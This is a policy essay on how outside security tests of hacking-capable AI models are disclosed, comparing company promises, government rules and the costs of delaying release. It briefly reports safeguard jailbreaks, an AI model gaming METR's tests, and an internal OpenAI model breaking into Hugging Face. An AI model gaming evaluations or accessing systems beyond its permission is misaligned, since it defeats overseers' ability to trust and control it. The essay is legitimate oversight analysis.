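How useful the public version is depends on the rules for removing material from it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers have narrowly defined rights to remove material, and that evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether any cut affects their conclusions. It also points out a weakness in METR's report on AI agents inside four companies. METR told readers that some supporting context was missing, but did not mark each place where it had removed something. A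 reader who finds no evidence for a claim can't tell whether METR had evidence and removed it. Marking every cut with a one-word reason, such as "security" or "commercial", would solve most of the problem.

An annex also means that very few people can check the testing. Government institutes already receive many details that the public does not, and they sometimes have only days to examine a model. Reed and colleagues (2025) argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a wider group of experts would find improvements that these institutes miss. Methods and budgets therefore belong in the public part, where outsiders can notice mistakes. The annex should contain only what would help an attacker or a competitor.

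### Are alarming reports a form of advertising?

A vendor that announces its model can break into almost anything is also telling security teams that they need to buy it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, and a sceptic could see that as good publicity. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and this distrust could feed such a suspicion.

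An accurate warning can also help sell a product, so the suspicion doesn't settle whether a report is true. Having the tester publish the report helps with accuracy. The AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated corporate attack, a result any vendor would be glad to quote. In the same article, it explained why its test network was easier to attack than many real ones, a caveat that a marketing department would probably have left out.

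Testers have interests too. Alarming findings bring them attention and perhaps more work, while a firm that hopes for another contract has reason to be polite to the vendor. Irregular used part of its article on GPT-6 Astra to praise OpenAI's commitment to testing and security. The praise may be deserved, but it seems out of place in an independent assessment. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. People who distrust these evaluators are unlikely to be reassured by warnings they publish.

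Selective publication is a harder problem. If a vendor can approve a report on frightening capabilities and hold up an embarrassing one about safeguards, the public may be misled even when everything published is accurate. *Evaluation Cards* asks testers to disclose restrictions on publication and explain how they handle unreported results. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. A tester could similarly publish its list of planned tests before running any of them, then account for each one.

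Readers can also check whether a report includes results that would hurt the vendor's sales, such as a high rate of false alarms, a broken safeguard or an agent that attacks the wrong company. OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, for example, is very hard to explain as advertising. Impressive hacking results attract security customers, so a report that includes them but no failures of this kind deserves more suspicion, whoever published it.

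### What a short public summary should contain

No existing standard quite fits a security-specialised model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for chemistry and biology, though they expect it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The international network's guidance leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, the two most important kinds here. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks. According to AISI, what evaluators should share is still an open question.

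The standards overlap enough to support a list of ten items, however:

- **Tester and payer.** ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties to be mandatory.
- **Version and access.** McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact version and the safeguards that were active. OpenAI adds the harness and the tools.
- **Dates.** *Evaluation Cards* asks for a timeline from the test to publication, including who saw the results first.
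- **Budget and number of attempts.** OpenAI's list includes tokens, retries, time and cost.
- **Results.** These should include how the tester treated cheating. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated task length fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from gaming the test.
- **Limits.** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding stays valid, so that readers know when an update has made it obsolete.
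- **What the vendor changed.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* asks developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, and to explain why they reject any important ones.

The next table scores three published accounts against these items, with one point for a clear statement and half a point for a partial one.

| Item | Microsoft on its assessor | AI Security Institute on Mythos Preview | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra |
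|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Payer | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Version tested | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Access | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Dates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of attempts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Results | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Limits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What the vendor changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 6½ | 3½ |

All three accounts name the model but not the checkpoint, and that omission mattered for Mythos Preview. The institute gets half a point on funding because it is plainly a government body but did not say who paid for its use of the model. It also gets half a point on access because it mentioned the model's network access but not whether the safeguards were on.

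Microsoft described its own red team's work in much more detail in the same model card, including the isolated network and the four skill areas the team tested. It could have described the outside assessment in the same way. Irregular's lower score has little to do with the zero-days. Disclosing who paid for the assessment, when it took place, its token budget and the number of attempts would not help anyone find the database flaw.

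A high total doesn't mean that the test was good, because a tester can describe a poor test perfectly. It means that readers have what they need to judge the test. All ten items fit into a short paragraph, as in this invented example:

> Northgate Labs tested release version 1.2 of Acme Shield from 1 to 19 June, for a fixed fee from Acme. Its testers used Acme's own harness, with the safeguards on and then off. The model had five attempts at each of 60 exploit tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and solved nine tasks at least once. Northgate found no cheating in those runs. The test networks had no human defenders. In 40 hours, the testers found one jailbreak that worked on most requests. Acme then changed its filter, and Northgate failed to break the new version in another eight hours. Northgate has withheld the jailbreak and two unfixed software flaws, and will publish details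 of the flaws by 30 September.

An attacker learns little from this except that a jailbreak once existed, but a buyer can see that the eight-hour retest is weak evidence for the new filter, because the first filter had taken up to 40 hours to break.

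## What do AI companies and governments do now?

Vendors mostly decide for themselves whether to publish anything like Northgate's summary. Outsiders tested most of the leading security models of 2026 in some form. But their own reports usually came out after the model's release, and some covered a different version from the one customers received.

### Eight releases in 2026

The table lists known outside tests of eight models. CAISI is the American counterpart of Britain's AISI.

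| Release | Outside testers | What they are known to have tested | What the public learned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | AISI | The model itself, then a newer checkpoint | AISI's article on the first checkpoint, in April |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | AISI | GPT-5.4, the base model | Scores for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI printed beside GPT-5.5's on 23 April |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Irregular, CAISI and AISI | Versions from before launch, including one that refused less | Summaries in OpenAI's system card, on the same day |
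| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The same three | GPT-5.5, as above | The results for GPT-5.5 |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, 27 July | An assessor that Microsoft did not name | The model, perhaps without the rest of MDASH | Three sentences in Microsoft's model card |
| GPT-6 Astra, by September | Irregular, Apollo Research and AISI | The model itself | Irregular's article, and AISI's hardest test on 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | AISI | The model itself, for four days before launch | AISI's article, on 1 December |
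| DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model | AISI | The public version, presumably after release | AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models |

No outside tester is known to have published its own report on any of these models before release. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5.5, whose system card included the findings of all three cyber testers on launch day. Customers could read those findings only in OpenAI's document.

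The delay was longer for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers had been using it for at least 11 days before they could read that it had taken over AISI's best-defended network in every run. OpenAI presumably knew the result much earlier.

The known tests relevant to OpenAI's permissive variants were run on the base models. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, the results should still be a fair guide to the variant's skill, because OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less. OpenAI also reports that CAISI's specialists switched to a version with fewer refusals whenever the launch version declined a request. The results can't show whether OpenAI gives the variant only to suitable customers.

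The same system card reports dates and versions better for its biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. The card states that these versions differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences. The summaries of the three cyber capability tests give no dates and mention no plan to repeat the tests.

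Outsiders also had a limited part in the main safety judgement about GPT-5.5, which was whether the model's hacking skills were "High" or "Critical", OpenAI's top level. To rule out Critical, OpenAI relied heavily on VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model searches for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The search can run for days and follow many lines of investigation at once. GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws but never built a complete working attack on its own, which OpenAI counted as evidence against a Critical rating.

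The outside testers' results came mostly from staged tasks and simulated networks. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 could significantly help novice or moderately skilled attackers, but that doesn't show whether the model can break into a hardened browser. A reader who doubted the rating would have had to trust OpenAI's own test on that question, which mattered most.

### What the companies have promised

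OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have made public promises about outside testing, and the earliest were the most demanding. In July 2023 the four companies and three others made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have models tested internally and externally before release, and to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. The promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time.

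The four companies signed looser commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risk, if at all, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

Neither set of commitments specified what a public account of an outside test had to contain. Microsoft had an outsider assess MAI-Cyber-1-Flash before release and mentioned the assessment in three sentences of its model card. That is a poor account of a test, but it arguably satisfies the 2023 promises, if they cover such a small model, and it is hard to identify a promise that Microsoft broke.

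Google departed more clearly from its promises in 2025. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the model card about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental, which shows how easily a company can avoid a duty that begins at "release" if it also decides what counts as a release. The same problem arises when a company gives only selected customers access to a model.

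OpenAI has described its approach in the most detail. It wrote in a November 2025 article on external testing that it had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It also has outsiders review its methods and invites specialists to try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5, biology experts tested their own scenarios on a version that answered any request, then scored how much it would have helped someone like themselves compared with a novice.

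OpenAI's article describes the company's current practice and makes few promises about what it will do. OpenAI writes that it "regularly" makes outside assessments public and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. It doesn't commit to an outside test of every model or variant, or to publishing the results before customers get access. It could therefore release a variant like GPT-5.5-Cyber without a separate outside test and without contradicting the article. Its contracts let it approve what testers publish, which is harder to reconcile with its promise of transparency.

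Anthropic's record is mixed too, since it has published unflattering results from a commissioned test but also approves reports by new evaluators.

### What governments require

Governments have added several sets of rules and agreements. Few require an outsider to test a model, and those that require publication require only summaries.

| Rule or agreement | Is outside testing required? | Is publication required? | Does it cover MAI-Cyber-1-Flash? |
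|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | Unknown, because the threshold is secret |
| Companies' agreements with CAISI | No, companies take part voluntarily | Apparently not | Possibly, since Microsoft has agreed to give access to models |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signatories promised to hire an auditor, but face no penalty if they don't | No | No, because Microsoft did not sign |
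| EU AI Act | The riskiest models need testing, but the vendor can do it | A summary of training data, but no test results | Probably only the lighter duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for the riskiest models | A summary, where necessary to reduce risk | Probably not the part on outside testing |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, a summary that includes the role of any outside testers | Probably not |
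| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | Probably not |

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is the American measure most directly concerned with hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes the final decision on the threshold.

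The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the government can help choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before the first trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Suppose a vendor plans to give a hacking model to 100 vetted companies on 1 October and sell it to the public from 1 December. The government's access would begin in early September at the earliest and end by 1 October. This timing suits security-specialised models because a gated release would otherwise give many organisations a dangerous model before any official had seen it.

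Thirty days is also much longer than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

The order explicitly bars using this part of it to create a compulsory licence or approval process. But the government seems to have other ways to stop a release, since it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later the same month. Developers would presumably consider those restrictions when deciding whether to volunteer their next model.

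The order doesn't require anyone to publish test results. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention sharing them with customers or the public. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, more available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital could therefore adopt a model that the government has tested without being able to see the results. The hospital could not use the order to demand them, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

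The order could cover even a small model like MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, because coverage depends on hacking ability, not size or computing power. The model's scores of zero on exploit writing suggest that it would fall below any sensible threshold on its own. MDASH, a system that combines it with GPT-5.4, might do much better, but the order refers to models throughout, so it is unclear whether the government would test the whole system.

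### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as a way to measure models' offensive abilities before the models become widely available. The White House did not release the framework. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

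OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the rules, so three of the companies whose models the government might test knew more about the rules than their customers did. Officials often consult companies when preparing technical rules, and these companies may well have caught mistakes. But officials usually publish the finished rules, which lets smaller vendors see what the government expects of them.

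Pressure to release the framework grew over the following weeks. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit and that the campaign group Protect Democracy had criticised the framework. The White House still had not released it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

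It makes sense to classify the tasks, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the basic procedure. The White House could keep the tasks secret and still disclose how a developer applies, how long testing usually takes and who sees the results. It could also list the models that have gone through the process, if their developers agree. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether a vendor took part.

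The Next Web argues that the framework, though formally voluntary, works as a gate in practice because companies cannot publicly challenge secret tests and thresholds. That may be right for a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill. Outsiders would find the claim hard to check, because the same secrecy hides whether any developer has refused and what happened if one did.

The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This slightly simplifies the order, which has the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency build the benchmark together and lets the NSA director decide the threshold. But Liu's main point holds, because nobody outside these agencies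 checks the work.

Liu proposes that government-funded research centres assess the standards. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers both manageable.

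This would be an improvement, because a classified benchmark can have broken tasks or too small a token budget, just as a public one can. The research centres would be independent of the vendors but would depend on the government for funding. Customers would have slightly more reason to trust the results but still couldn't read them.

Liu also wants the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners. At present, an electricity company that is refused early access to a covered model can't find out what it would need to change. Publishing the criteria would be fairly safe, because knowing them wouldn't easily let an attacker qualify as an electricity company.

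### Agreements with the US testing centre

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under separate agreements with companies. Its predecessor signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which allowed it to access major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, as are those between Britain's AISI and vendors.

The agreements have led to tests before release, as with GPT-5.5, but little public detail about them. The GPT-5.5 system card has two short paragraphs on CAISI's hacking work and two more on its biology work, with no benchmark names or scores. AISI published task counts, token budgets and success rates for comparable work, so a government institute can disclose more than CAISI did without causing obvious harm.

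The June order could also reduce CAISI's role. It gives the main responsibilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and has them consult the Commerce Department. If cyber testing moves from CAISI to a classified process, the public may get even less information than the current two paragraphs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the findings.

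According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed the accord and circulated a draft. The accord is one page long and sets no penalties. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed. Microsoft, the vendor of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, has therefore not promised to hire an auditor under the accord.

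The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each signatory has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

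Oddly, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could correctly find that a company met them even if they were weak. Auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company that signed a contract on 31 December and received its first report in 2028 would have met the deadline.

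The audits may also have little to do with a model's hacking skill. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The controls seem aimed at preventing accidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. That is sensible, and an auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI had seen warning signs and restarted its tests. But such an audit wouldn't show a buyer how well a new model finds flaws, or a hospital how easily a criminal could get access to it.

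The auditors report to the board, and neither the accord's four steps nor the December deadlines include publication. A board that learns of a serious problem can delay the release, which may protect the public better than a report that few people read, but it can also accept the risk without telling anyone.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps. There are currently very few auditors, and the accord's most useful effect might be to create steady work for them.

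### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, keep technical documents that include its test results, and give those documents to regulators on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models adversarially and reducing the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

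The Act lets providers do this testing themselves. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk and lists cyberattacks among the dangers to assess. Companies that have signed this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the independent testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

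The exception for similar models could matter a lot for security products. A vendor might argue that a permissive variant needs no new outside test because it has the same skills as its base model. That argument is weak if the main change was to remove refusals, because the variant is less safe by design unless customer vetting makes up for it. The exception for vendors that look for an outside tester and fail to find one could also be used often, since few firms test hacking ability.

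Signatories send a full report on the model to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive details. The Code comes fairly close to requiring outside testing, but the regulator sees much more than the public does.

Microsoft seems to accept that the Act's basic duties apply to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. In its July data summary, Microsoft states that it placed the model on the EU market on 27 July and that it has signed the Code of Practice. The stricter duties are another matter. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. The model has 5 billion active parameters, and Microsoft reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text:

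6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^23 operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Even with 30 trillion tokens, the total would be less than a tenth. The estimate leaves out some later training and any extra computing that went into MAI-Thinking-1, the model at the start of the chain, which may be larger. Including these could raise the total considerably, but probably not above the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do.

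The data summary shows how poorly the lighter duties fit a security product. It lists the languages in the training text, Microsoft's use of its Bing crawler, and the dates of the crawling, but the form has no section on outside testing. The summary does disclose that Microsoft removed material found in evaluation benchmarks from its public training data, which bears on Microsoft's benchmark claims. But Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether CyberGym was among them.

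### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to requiring publication than the federal measures do. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially changed version. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

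SB 53 doesn't require third-party evaluation, but developers must report how much outsiders were involved, even if they weren't involved at all. If the law applied to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft would have had to describe the extent of its assessor's involvement, though not necessarily name the assessor. But by the estimate above, the model used about one three-hundredth of the computing power needed for the law to apply.

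Compute is a reasonable way to identify the most capable general models, but it works badly for specialised ones. A small model trained in one dangerous skill could be better at it than a much larger general model. The size of one component is also a poor measure of what a system like MDASH can do.

SB 53 may work better for permissive variants of large models. It treats making a model available to outside users as deployment, so a vendor can't avoid the report by restricting access to vetted customers. It is less clear whether a variant like GPT-5.5-Cyber is "substantially" changed. OpenAI could argue that the skills are nearly the same, while a regulator could reply that a model that will attack a live server on request is a different product. The law also focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many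 attacks, including most break-ins at a single hospital.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely follows California's law, and it was due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies less time than California's law does to report serious incidents, but neither law requires outside testing before release.

Congress could weaken both laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would set up a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If a final version overrode California's and New York's reporting duties without replacing them, developers would no longer have to tell the public even whether outsiders had taken part in testing.

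## Should publication be a condition of release?

No law yet requires a vendor to publish third-party findings before releasing a security-specialised model. Under a publication rule, the vendor would have to make the tester's report, or a safe summary of it, public before customers could get the model. The rule would set no pass mark, so a vendor could publish an unfavourable report and still release the model. Anthropic went further in one respect in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

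### Reasons to require it

Buyers have trouble checking a vendor's claims themselves. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

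Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since most of the flaws were still unfixed. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating, so the model's count of serious flaws was about 60% too high, which a buyer would want to know. But the reviewers could produce those figures only after the model had worked on real software for some time, which weakens the case for requiring all the evidence before release.

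Vendors also profit from flattering results. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) objects that the developer controls what gets tested, how it is tested, and what the public hears. Scale sells evaluations, so it would gain from a rule requiring published tests, but its description fits Microsoft's launch well.

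Rivals and researchers can sometimes expose an exaggeration without a publication requirement. Microsoft corrected its CyberGym claim, but only after several news outlets had repeated it. A false claim about a gated model's safeguards would be harder to expose.

People harmed in an attack that uses a model usually have no contract with its vendor. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a company may release a model too readily if outsiders bear the harm from misuse. Stronger liability could correct this without a publication rule, but a hospital suing over an attack would first have to show which model the intruder had used, and it may never find out.

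The case for requiring publication is strongest with open-weight models, because releasing a dangerous one creates what AISI calls a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". By contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the US government restricted them.

Irreversibility also has a benefit, because no vendor can refuse service to people who run an open-weight model themselves or take the model away from them. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first gave the attack records to commercial models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real exploits. According to Commey, the investigators finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

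### What delay costs defenders

OpenAI objects to anyone trying "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants as many legitimate defenders as possible to have advanced tools. It was arguing about access, but a compulsory wait for published testing would also keep tools from defenders, while attackers can use rival models.

Commey's model can be used to estimate how a delay in release would affect defenders. It assumes that attackers have a constant daily chance of getting a comparable model, and that defenders, once they have access, have a constant daily chance of turning it into working protection. If this takes attackers six months on average and defenders three, defenders finish first 67% of the time. A rule that delays defenders' access by four weeks lowers that to 57%.

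Six months is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. A particular attacker might be faster, by stealing access, or slower. Edward Wu of Dropzone AI expected attackers to need 12 to 18 months, according to SecurityBrief UK. If they took 15 months on average, the same delay would lower the defenders' chances by only about five percentage points.

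The best reply to OpenAI is that defenders often have too few people to fix flaws, and a new model doesn't supply more people. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic noted that many patches were still on the way and that it had probably missed some patches, but it agreed that fixing had become the bottleneck. In the example above, cutting the defenders' average time from three months to two would raise their chances from 57% to 64% despite the four-week delay.

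That reply is weaker for organisations with many engineers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and a month's wait would have left those flaws in place a month longer.

### Would a gated release find the problems anyway?

OpenAI also argues that it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them. Similarly, Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) says the company set cautious safeguards at first and might relax them after seeing how the model handled customers' legitimate work. A laboratory test would be a poor substitute for that experience.

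But a small group of friendly customers will mostly discover that safeguards are too strict, because they have little reason to spend a week trying to misuse the model. They may also be unable to tell anyone what they find. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic's partners were under confidentiality agreements until the company relaxed the terms about a month after launch. A vetted customer can also be careless. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that getting access from the vendor doesn't make a company ready to use such a model.

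### False confidence, small firms and foreign models

Stan (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* that Narayan, Britain's AI minister, thinks testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences. A published test report could lead a hospital to put off that work.

Fable 5 shows that a good test result can leave open whether a model is safe to release. Before launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after release, the government restricted the model because researchers at Amazon had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

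The testers may still have been right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, and it complained that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases in the industry. That would be a serious objection to a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards, but a publication rule would only require the vendor to disclose how its safeguards had performed in testing.

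Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a trusted process for checking such claims, and proposes a statutory review agency. A published outside report might have helped officials judge whether Amazon's finding was new or serious. It would have needed a common scale. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

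- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

Microsoft was already a partner in this work when its model card reported "no critical-severity findings" without giving a severity scale. A report that used the scale and stated when its results would expire would be much harder to mistake for a certificate.

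A waiting period would also be harder on small firms. A large vendor can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the shorter access period in the final version of the June executive order could reduce the burden on developers. Fitting the test to the model would also help, but exempting companies based only on their size would be a mistake, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

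Developers abroad may ignore the rule. Scale AI expects Chinese laboratories not to give the US government early access voluntarily, and wants the government to be able to test their models within days of release. Outsiders can do this without the developer's help, sometimes even before the parameters are published. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and published the parameters 11 days later. Outsiders could have tested the hosted version during those days, though AISI planned to wait for the parameters. An early warning would have given defenders some time, but it couldn't have stopped the release.

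A condition on release would not cover the dangers of unreleased models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The main model in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that had not been released. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. This would cover internal accidents without delaying releases, but it would apply only after an incident had occurred. Requiring both incident reports and published testing before release would work better than requiring either alone.

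### When does waiting pay?

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple calculation can show where each one matters. Waiting for a test pays when

*chance of finding a serious problem × harm avoided by acting on it > cost of the test + benefit lost by delay*

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues formally that an evaluation is valuable only if somebody repairs something because of it. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every two weeks, but the working system changed only three times in five months. If a vendor would release its model unchanged whatever the tester found, testing prevents no harm unless the published report helps other people protect themselves.

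The table applies the formula to two invented models. All the numbers are illustrative, and the test delays each release by four weeks.

| | Gated model with modest skill | Highly capable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a serious problem | 10% | 20% |
| Harm avoided by acting on it | $3 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $300,000 | $100 million |
| Cost of the test | $170,000 | $500,000 |
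| Benefit lost by delay | $1 million | $40 million |
| Result of waiting | Loses $870,000 | Gains $59.5 million |

The $3 million for the gated model is based on the assumptions that the vendor would otherwise take 12 weeks to notice the problem and that each week would bring $250,000 of harm. The lost benefit is based on an assumed 50 customers who would each gain $5,000 a week. Delaying release until the test is finished costs far more than it saves. But the vendor could release the model and test it during the first four weeks. This would avoid eight weeks of harm instead of 12 and save $200,000 on average, so a test costing $170,000 would be just worthwhile.

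The answer would reverse if the possible harm were about four times as large, or $11.7 million. Harm of that size is conceivable for MDASH as a whole, since Microsoft has not published an exploit-writing score for it.

The answer also reverses if each customer loses less than $650 a week by waiting. Customers who wait lose only the new model's improvement on what they already have, which may be much smaller than the product's full benefit. The loss could easily have been below $650 for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, because MDASH's customers already had an older version of the system, and Suleyman and Gallot presented the new model largely as a way to halve its cost.

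The case for delaying the open-weight model depends on attackers needing this particular release. If they could do 60% of the harm with other models anyway, the expected harm avoided falls to $40 million, which is too little to justify waiting. Commey's more detailed model has a similar threshold, because withholding a release becomes less useful as attackers find substitutes faster. A spy agency may already have a substitute, but an amateur who can't get one gains nearly the full benefit of a free download. If there are enough such amateurs, withholding can remain the better choice however quickly spy agencies find substitutes.

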